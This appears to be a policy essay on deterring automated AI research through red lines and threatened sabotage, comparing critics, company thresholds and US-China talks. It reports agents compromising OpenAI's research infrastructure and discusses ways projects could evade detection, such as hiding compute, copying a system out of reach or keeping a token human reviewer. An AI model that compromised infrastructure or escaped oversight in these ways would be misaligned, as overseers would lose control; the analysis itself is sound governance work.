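A company that knows its rival will tolerate assisted research can also invest in it with less fear of sabotage, which makes staying behind the line more valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, which would also reduce each side's fear that the other is about to win. The line would lose this benefit if whoever drew it attacked projects that had not crossed it.

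Suppose that the crossing time is six months and the response time two months before the announcement, and that they are three months and one and a half months afterwards. The crossing time has fallen proportionally more, so the chance of finishing undisturbed rises from 0.05 to 0.135. A state that previously needed no further deterrent must now expect to lose about 4 if it fails in order to be deterred. The line still holds if the announcement makes the threat credible enough for the state to expect that loss, or if safer research raises the value of staying behind the line from 10 to 14.

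With the prize unchanged, the announcement weakens deterrence by denial only if it shortens the crossing by a larger proportion than it shortens the response. If the response time had also halved, to one month, the chance of success would have stayed at 5 per cent. A more credible threat and safer research can make up for a modest loss of deterrence, but not a very large one. If preparation cut the crossing to two weeks while the response still took a month and a half, the state would have to expect a loss of about 217 to be deterred.

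An announcement might also make a rival value recursion more. According to Mazarr, neither government yet behaves as if a moment of decisive defeat is approaching, and Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If Washington declared that a recursion would justify attacks on Chinese territory, it would tell those sceptics that the American government considers recursion decisive. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival, but it would be hard to make such an announcement without overselling it.

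Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, to reduce the danger of a race in which everyone expects the winner to gain an overwhelming advantage. A state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic, which makes waiting more attractive. But the same defenses would also shield a recursion from attack, and a rival that saw them being built could not easily tell their purpose. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only a missile attack could stop them, and that deterrence based on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable.

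### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025. On speed, they took Abecassis to mean that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. They said most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at "months to years", which would leave plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, had considered a much faster case of minutes, hours or days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff.

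If a recursion takes years, the finish-line argument fails unless the rival can barely detect it or stopping is as bad as being attacked. If it takes months, the argument may hold. With a response time of two months, a six-month recursion is too slow to be worth starting, but a three-month recursion succeeds more than a fifth of the time, and deterring it takes a loss of 16. Hendrycks and Khoja's range includes both durations.

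The crossing state cares about when sabotage can no longer undo its gain, so the time to superintelligence may also be the wrong thing to measure. That point could come sooner if a half-finished system were already good enough at computer security to protect the project, or if its owners had copied it to places their rival couldn't find. It could also come later. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that engineering and production come between an idea for a weapon and its use. A state with a superintelligence but no new weapons might remain vulnerable for some time.

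Fearon also doubts that the prize is as large as the finish-line argument requires. He doesn't expect AGI to give any state high confidence that it could destroy a well-organised nuclear force in a first strike. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop an enemy from smuggling bombs into ports. If he is right, the winner of the race would gain a lot but could not dictate to a nuclear power. In the model, a state would not attempt even the two-week crossing for a prize worth less than about 13. Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought it could win everything would sprint anyway.

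*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) allows that a state could cross the line without winning. In one of its scenarios, the United States gets through a recursion without sabotage and keeps control of it, but ends up with neither a superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States has angered a nuclear rival for very little.

The speed of a recursion also affects how much a state gains from it. Delaney thinks China might miss a very fast recursion, but a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, because China could catch up or steal the results. He expects something in between, lasting months to years, that China would probably have time to notice. The link between speed and gain helps defenders of a recursion line, since the slow crossings that are easiest to stop are also the least worth attempting.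 But a fast recursion would be the most valuable and the hardest to interrupt, so a government that thought it could achieve one would be the hardest to deter.

Mazarr questions whether there is a finish line. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. This would remove the reason to sprint, but it would also make the red line harder to recognise, since the start of full automation would be one small step among many. He accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold emerged and forced one side to contemplate defeat.

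Nobody has observed this kind of recursion, so the dispute over how long it would take rests on forecasts. Governments' response time has received less attention, although they have more control over it. They could rehearse the decision and time it, but they would have good reasons to keep an embarrassing result secret.

In case a recursion turns out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a fallback in which inspections and other forms of transparency could let states commit to earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. MIRI had already objected to part of this in April. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a convincing threat about a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor the line without inspections. Abecassis considers whether the state could instead threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI, but he expects states to resist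 that kind of blackmail.

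## September 2025: The argument that the line can steady both sides

Hendrycks and Khoja thought many critics had blamed deterrence for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. For example, a government that knows little about a rival's AI may attack too early, whether or not anybody has announced a red line. They also expected less of sabotage than the critics did. They thought the threat of sabotage was worth making even if sabotage only delayed a determined rival by some years, while governments worked towards a system they could verify.

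Some critics had objected that MAIM had no red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that recursion is a useful red line, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. These answers could both be true, but a government would struggle to act on both at once, because making clear to a rival what is allowed removes the uncertainty that a vague line relies on.

### Steering a rival towards safer methods

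A state that wants more powerful AI can buy more chips, train more researchers, give them better AI assistants, or let AI systems do the research alone. Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten sabotage only over the last of these, which they consider especially risky. A rival would then have to consider the risk of sabotage if it chose that method, but not if it chose the others. Even a government determined to build superintelligence might therefore choose a slower and safer method.

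Hendrycks and Khoja also think such threats would make a rival's intentions easier to judge. A state that meant to cross the line anyway would have to protect its data centres against the sabotage it expected. If it did so while refusing inspections and talks, and carried on through milder sabotage, they would consider its hostile intentions confirmed. Other states could then justify "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify.

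But a company may protect its data centres for other reasons. Several AI companies publish policies on how capable their models can become before they need stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer whose AI can automate AI research should be able to stop even top-tier states from stealing that AI. Anthropic thinks this would require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

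A company that followed this advice would harden its data centres just as it approached a recursion, and a foreign intelligence service might mistake that for preparation to cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to a race should not want the highest level of security. However, a data centre that foreign saboteurs can get into is also easier to steal from.

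A public line might also change what each government expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* includes a set of payoffs in which two states get 3 points each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Only the order of these figures matters. A state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains a point if its rival races, so even a slight doubt about the rival is a reason to race.

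If the threat of sabotage lowered the value of racing alone to 2, a state would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. The threat would give each state a reason to hold back if its rival did, and the announcement might convince each state that its rival would.

MAIM works only if the governments concerned already believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* draws on the study of nuclear crises to warn that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word", and an announcement would also reduce that danger.

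### Whether recursion is a natural stopping place

Schelling thought a line holds best if both sides notice it, if it differs in kind from what lies beside it, and if there is no equally obvious line further on. There is no obvious line beyond recursion. Each generation of AI systems would design the next, and Delaney observes that even superintelligence has no discrete threshold, since what matters is how far ahead one side is. A government that tolerated a rival's recursion would struggle to name a later point at which it would resist, so the rival has some reason to expect resistance at recursion itself. Fully automated research also seems to differ in kind from assisted research, because it involves no people.

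Schelling also predicted that if people separately wrote out limits on nuclear weapons, they would agree only on simple, all-or-nothing rules. Something similar has since happened with AI.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". One was that no AI system should be able "to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...", including by creating new systems with similar or greater abilities. The other four concerned power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

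The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This created no commitments, but it meant that officials in Beijing had heard of a similar line a year before the MAIM proposal appeared. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later called on developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines.

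AI companies have drawn comparable lines for themselves. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI would recognise this either by an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its example is a generation that takes 4 weeks, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. The company says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

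Anthropic also has two tests. Its models would reach the threshold if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

| Source | All-or-nothing wording | Speed of progress | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | "fully autonomous AI research and development" | None given | Sabotage by rivals |
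| IDAIS | Self-improvement "without explicit human approval and assistance" | None given | National regulation and limits on market access |
| OpenAI | "fully automated AI R&D" | Five times the 2024 pace | A halt until safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic | AI that can "fully substitute" for all its researchers | Twice the previous pace | A strong argument that the system is safe |

Much as Schelling would have expected, all four sources single out research that no longer needs people, but the two companies that also set a speed threshold chose different ones. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup would come too late. At five times the old pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress.

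The critique instead proposes halting development when AI can complete half of the tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An outsider could check this more easily. But nothing about two months would lead rival governments to expect each other to choose it over one month or three.

These choices were not entirely independent. OpenAI notes that parts of its framework parallel Anthropic's policy. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line and refers to the Beijing statement. Borrowing makes the agreement weaker evidence that the line is naturally obvious. Borrowing matters less for coordination, since Schelling's players could converge on a letter just because one of them had mentioned it.

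Red lines have also been proposed for things other than recursion. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas in which participants suggested red lines, from psychological manipulation to lethal autonomous weapons. Loss of control was one of the seven, and participants did not fully agree on specific lines. But few of the other areas would give rival states a place to stop in a race. For example, two governments could both ban autonomous weapons and still not know where the other's AI research would stop.

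The company thresholds are better evidence of which line people notice than of whether they would stop there. They concern what a model can do, whereas a recursion is something a project does. Companies can also change the thresholds. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set one at AI able to do all the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher". By July 2026 the test was whether AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic also faces a commercial version of the assurance problem between states. It says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

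OpenAI has already reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to that threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it and would be released with stronger safeguards. This was consistent with the framework, which allows development to continue once adequate safeguards exist. But rivals don't expect each other to stop for good at a line that a company may cross after taking precautions.

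### A single human reviewer

A project can approach full automation gradually. Delaney calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous", and thinks the United States could use salami tactics, adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs in steps so small that China would never have an obvious moment to intervene. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Mint also cites an Associated Press finding that some companies count any AI feedback on a model as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work.

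Even Hendrycks and Khoja are not quite consistent. They define a recursion as "fully autonomous", but elsewhere in the essay they say human oversight during one would be "minimal". If one person must approve each new model, oversight is minimal but the research is not fully autonomous. The Beijing wording is slightly stricter because it requires human assistance as well as approval, but a reviewer who occasionally helped with an experiment might satisfy it.

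Keeping such a reviewer would slow a state's research very little. The original MAIM paper assumed that a recursion could fit ten years of progress into one. If one person had to approve fifty major changes during that year, and all work stopped for a day each time, the ten years of progress would take 415 days instead of 365. Research would still run almost nine times as fast as before.

In these circumstances a state would have hardly any reason to cross the line, because it could get most of the benefit without doing so. The line would appear to hold but would prevent very little. A rival that realised this would have to consider sabotaging permitted research, and then staying behind the line would no longer keep anyone safe.

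The companies' speed tests would deal with this problem, because a ninefold acceleration exceeds both Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's, however many people remain on the staff. But the two companies disagree on these tests, and OpenAI's second sign takes several months to confirm. An all-or-nothing rule about people is easier to agree on but also easier to evade. A government could tighten it by requiring human researchers to choose the direction of the work and understand each change, but then it would have to judge how much understanding is enough.

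### The case for staying vague

Hendrycks and Khoja consider it more important that deterrence can work without a precise line. They accept that a vague threat against "AGI" would not usefully shape a rival's expectations. But they note that American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Although the generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, no rival has yet taken down the American power grid.

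We may learn little about recursion from this example. Nobody knows whether any rival wanted to black out the United States in peacetime. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between states are already normal, so if the nuclear threat works, it prevents the worst attacks but not the many smaller ones. A state that gradually automates its research would be more like the states behind the smaller attacks.

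Delaney's own example is Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No public rule specifies what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Delaney thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew that intrusions would always go unpunished. That is probably true, but it only shows that a vague threat deters better than no threat, not that it deters better than a clear one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare deterrence with law, which often requires people to do what is "reasonable" and still influences their behaviour. By contrast, they call tax law, which relies much more on exact rules, particularly fragile. They don't explain why, but a familiar reason is that taxpayers who know exactly where a threshold lies can arrange their affairs to fall just short of it. A government preparing for a recursion could do the same with a precise red line, so the example supports the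 critics who fear that an announcement would help a state prepare.

"Reasonable" works in law partly because courts decide what it means, and people can learn from earlier cases. States have no such court, and if the first recursion succeeded, there might be no later case in which to apply the lesson. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that continuing talks between governments would partly serve the same purpose. Talks could also update the line as the technology changes, which matters because, as *Against racing to AGI* puts it, AI is "a moving target" in a way that nuclear weapons are not. But a line is less likely to become a tradition if governments keep revising it.

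These examples are vague mostly about where the line is. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends instead on uncertainty about whether anyone could control events after the line is crossed. An American president deciding whether a blackout deserves a nuclear response is still in control.

A small example shows the possible benefits and the drawbacks of hiding the line. Suppose that a government secretly sets its line somewhere between 80 and 100 per cent automation, with every point equally likely. Its rival gains 1 from each extra percentage point of automation and would lose 10 if the government responded.

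When the rival has automated 80 per cent of its research, the next percentage point has a one-in-twenty chance of crossing the line. The expected loss is 0.5, so the rival goes on. At 90 per cent the chance is one in ten and the expected loss is 1, so it stops. The secret line has kept the rival well short of full automation, as Mueller thought a vague threat might. But there is an even chance that the line was below 90 per cent and the rival crossed it without knowing. If the loss from the response were only 4, the rival would continue to 96 per cent and cross the line four times out of five.

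Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a rival might cross the line by mistake. They say that if talks have failed, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." Delaney similarly expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened.

However, Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on a victim knowing who sabotaged its project. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but it is a poor way to warn a rival. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software fault, they learn nothing about where Beijing has drawn its line.

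Even if Washington received China's warning, it might think China was bluffing, because, as Delaney recalls, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China did carry out serious sabotage. Combined with his doubts about whether China would see the danger and act on it, this leaves about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as its supporters predict.

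### A clear line with a risky approach

A government could combine clarity and uncertainty by announcing that it would do everything in its power to stop a recursion, while responding to the steps that lead up to one in ways whose effects nobody could fully predict. For instance, it might launch a small cyberattack against a rival that began to conceal its computing power. The attack might fail, or it might do more damage than intended and start a crisis.

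In the earlier model, an announced line let a state prepare so well that its chance of completing a recursion rose to 0.135. With a prize of 100, crossing was worth more than the 10 it would get by staying put. If the preparations take eight steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of provoking a response that ends the attempt, the total risk is 34 per cent. The chance of success then falls to 0.135 × 0.66, or about 0.09. Crossing is now worth about 9, so the state stays put even if failure carries no penalty (L = 0). At least six steps are needed for this effect.

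The same risk would not by itself deter a state that could finish a recursion in two weeks while its rival took a month and a half to respond. It would still reduce the loss needed to deter that state from about 217 to 72.

Because the risk arises at each step, the state could avoid most of it by making all its preparations in one move. Its chance of success would then be almost 0.13, which would make crossing the line worthwhile.

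The design's main drawback is that it limits how risky permitted research can be. If that research carried the same 34 per cent risk, the value of staying behind the line would fall from 10 to 6.6. Crossing would still be worth about 9, so it would again be the better choice. In this example, permitted research can carry a risk of about 10 per cent, or two of the eight steps, before the deterrent fails.

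So the risky steps have to be ones that a law-abiding project can avoid. The milestones that companies use for their own precautions make sense as prompts for safety work, but they would not be suitable here because companies that never intend to start a recursion will pass them too. OpenAI, for example, requires tighter security when a model reaches its "High" level of self-improvement, one level below Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic likewise suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter precautions.

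A later proposal has the same problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested adjustable limits on AI capabilities, which companies could pass only after proving that they had adequate safeguards. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A government that launched even a minor attack based on such a number would be taking a great risk.

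Better candidates would be steps that matter mainly to a state preparing to cross the line, such as dismissing the last human reviewers or hiding computing capacity. A decision to stop keeping records of AI development would also be suspicious if rival governments had agreed to keep them. Anthropic plans to keep similar records, with central logs of all its critical AI development that AI would search for signs of trouble. But without inspections, a foreign government would find it hard to detect any of these steps.

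## 2026: AI companies report how close they are to the line

A foreign government without inspectors can still read what American AI companies publish about themselves. In 2026, two of these companies reported how much of their own research they had handed over to AI.

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

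OpenAI had set both deadlines almost a year earlier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced them on a livestream, according to The Information. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* dates the announcement to October 2025.

### What the two companies measure

OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from its own staff's use of AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Before June, they had worked less time than the staff. As eWeek points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps the best answer has used four agents' time to do one job.

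People still do the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people intervened at least once in over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

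Anthropic used a different measure, estimating in September that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, one of its two tests for automated research.

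The two sets of figures are hard to compare because OpenAI describes what kind of task its system can do, while Anthropic estimates how much of the whole job its system leads. A company could have an AI intern that meets OpenAI's definition without letting it lead any of the work. Both companies also evaluated their own systems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work.

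The proportion of code that AI writes is a poorer guide to how close a company is to the line, because it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. The reported figures also differ between The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

AI does best when somebody has already made that decision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, their scores were too high for the test to distinguish between them.

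Agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An OpenAI model did no better on the one paper the team tried it on. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit OpenAI's finding that agents build far more than they plan.

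### How much speed a crossing would add

Anthropic's 26 per cent doesn't mean that it is a quarter of the way to recursion, because when one part of a job gets faster, the remaining parts limit the speed of the whole. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

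| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

This is only a rough guide, since Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead. But it helps explain how Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. It also suggests that the tenfold speed-up assumed in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a long way off, because AI would have to take over at least nine-tenths of the work.

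The later steps in the table increase the pace much more than the early ones. Going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it, as did the first 50 per cent. A state close to the line might therefore expect to gain a great deal by removing its last few researchers, and the finish-line argument depends on the reward for crossing being large.

However, computing power also limits how fast research can go. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Suppose that the remaining human work takes 5 per cent of the time research originally took, experiments nobody can hurry take another 10 per cent, and nothing else takes any time. Research would already be running 6.7 times as fast as it originally did. Crossing the line by removing the human work would raise this to 10 times, an increase of only 50 per cent.

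If experiments are the main bottleneck, then, a company can get most of the benefit of automation while staying behind the line. Anthropic seems to expect something like this. According to The Decoder, the company considers three futures possible. Progress could stall, AI could improve itself without people, or people could keep control of the direction of research while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic sees itself on the path to the last of these, which a red line at full automation would permit.

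As in the example of the single human reviewer, crossing the line would add less speed than the finish-line argument assumes, but the line would also give a rival less protection.

### A goal that companies already have

According to the finish-line argument, announcing a red line gives a rival a reason to hurry. But OpenAI chose automated research as a goal without prompting from a foreign government. It expects automation to make advanced AI cheaper. It also hopes an automated researcher could help with alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and develop defences against dangerous AI.

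OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that whether to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. Its automated researcher is supposed to work "under human supervision", so the company could meet its 2028 target without crossing a red line drawn at fully autonomous research. But it would then be very close to that line, with a system that might need only new instructions to work unsupervised.

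Some people who run these projects worry about where they lead. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In a 22 November essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

Companies already have the goal, so a threat from Beijing or Washington might add little to their desire to reach it, but it could change who controls the work. A company decides when to automate the next job by considering its costs, its customers and the safety of its systems. If its government came to see automated research as a contest with a foreign power, officials might take over the project, move it somewhere secret and decide when to cross the line. Only then would the project look much like the sprint that the finish-line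 argument describes.

A threat could also make the companies less open. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it plans to keep publishing its own figures as far as security and trade secrets allow. If a rival had promised to sabotage any project that reached full automation, it might use each new figure to decide when to attack. Companies would then have good reasons to stop publishing, or to choose a definition that always left them just short of the line, and the rival would take longer to notice a crossing.

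Without those figures, an outsider might see very little, as OpenAI's account of its summer suggests. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, because of the model's possible cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models' share of the same kind of training rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

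Together, these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Someone measuring a data centre's electricity use could easily have missed that OpenAI had cut this work on its newest models by more than half. A company that moved the same computers from supervised research to a recursion might be just as hard to catch. Sabotage could also achieve little, because a company that can't train one model may train another instead.

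On the other hand, a red line could give companies a reason to stop that the market doesn't. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. A company that wants such a mechanism might welcome a red line that governments enforced.

Such a line would have worked better before the companies set their targets. Like Kennedy's warning about Cuba, it would now come after the decision it was meant to prevent. A government that threatened OpenAI's project now would still be deterring it, because the recursion has not begun, but it would face some of the difficulties of compellence, because OpenAI has already spent heavily and told the public what it means to build and by when. The target's mention of supervision helps, because OpenAI could stop short of the line and still say it had succeeded.

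An American president who wanted to respect China's line would also have to restrain companies that he doesn't run. A company might drift across the line for commercial reasons while its government is focused on something else. This differs from the finish-line argument, in which a state chooses to cross.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Hendrycks had expected the superpowers to cooperate on this kind of danger.

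The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

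China described the same agreement more modestly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording" for the name, without adopting it.

Such a channel could help governments that had a red line. An American official who noticed something odd at a Chinese data centre could ask about it before anyone recommended sabotage. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

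In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. UDN reported that the next session would be on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

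Rules about releasing AI models could miss recursive self-improvement. A company could let its AI systems design several generations of successors inside its own data centres and release none of them. A government that tested only the models on sale might not learn about this until it was over.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

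Bessent later described a more specific agreement between the two presidents, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included it.

None of these statements mentions automated AI research. In the dialogue, neither government has publicly named a recursion, let alone threatened sabotage over one.

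Even so, the talks have produced a simple rule of the kind Schelling described. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and two years later the same idea reappeared in a wider agreement about military AI. Both governments now use similar words for the rule that a human must be involved. If they ever looked for a limit on AI research, they might well start with that rule.

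But they might mean different things by it. Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and then in "major" military actions, and governments can argue for a long time about which actions are major. In research, one government might think human control requires people to choose every experiment, while the other might accept a supervisor who can switch the system off.

The US government also shows little sign of wanting a limit. Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump can hardly promise Beijing that American companies will stop at a red line if he refuses to restrain them.

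A line would not give Chinese companies much assurance at present either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. It had commercial and military reasons, and the restrictions apply whether or not anyone in China is automating AI research, so stopping short of a recursion would not restore China's access. The shortage may also make a Chinese sprint slower, and so easier to interrupt.

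### Making a crossing less rewarding

Some researchers at RAND would rather make a rival's breakthrough easier to survive than threaten to prevent it. In Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would be open about its intentions, and would use new abilities with restraint so that other countries did not expect it to subjugate them. It would also keep investing in AI, watch foreign progress closely and prepare American society for attacks and accidents.

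Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. He also doubts the threat is believable, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

In the earlier model of the decision to cross, if both sides kept the promise in Mazarr's plan not to sabotage each other, every crossing would succeed, and either side would gain by crossing whenever the prize was worth more than staying put. On its own, the promise would remove the main obstacle to a recursion. Mazarr can accept this because he doesn't expect superintelligence to give anyone complete dominance. If he is wrong, the country that kept its promise would have given up its best chance to stop a rival.

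Resilience, by contrast, would help even if the threat of sabotage remained. Suppose better defences reduced the prize from 100 to 30, and second place became safer, so that staying behind the line was worth 20 instead of 10. With an average response time of two months, the risk of failure alone would deter any crossing that took longer than about 25 days, compared with 4.6 months before. To deter a two-week crossing, a rival would have to threaten a loss of about 15, down from 307.

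These numbers are invented, but the size of the change matters because punishments that large may be impossible to make credible. A government that can reduce what a rival gains by crossing the line has less need for threats. It can also start before anyone agrees on what a recursion is or how to detect one.

Frelinger and Mueller have a similar aim in their Rideout strategy of April 2026. They want the United States to strengthen the AI industry and develop ways to counter the military abilities that rivals may gain from AI. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They do not propose to win the race or slow it down.

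Resilience can also work against a red line, depending on what a government protects. Mazarr counts hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities as resilience, along with protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity and planning for disasters. Hiding a data centre makes a recursion harder to find, but strengthening the power grid doesn't. In the example above, if concealment raised the average response time from two months to six, crossings of up to about two and a half months would again be worthwhile. A government that wanted both resilience and an enforceable line would do better to start with the grid.

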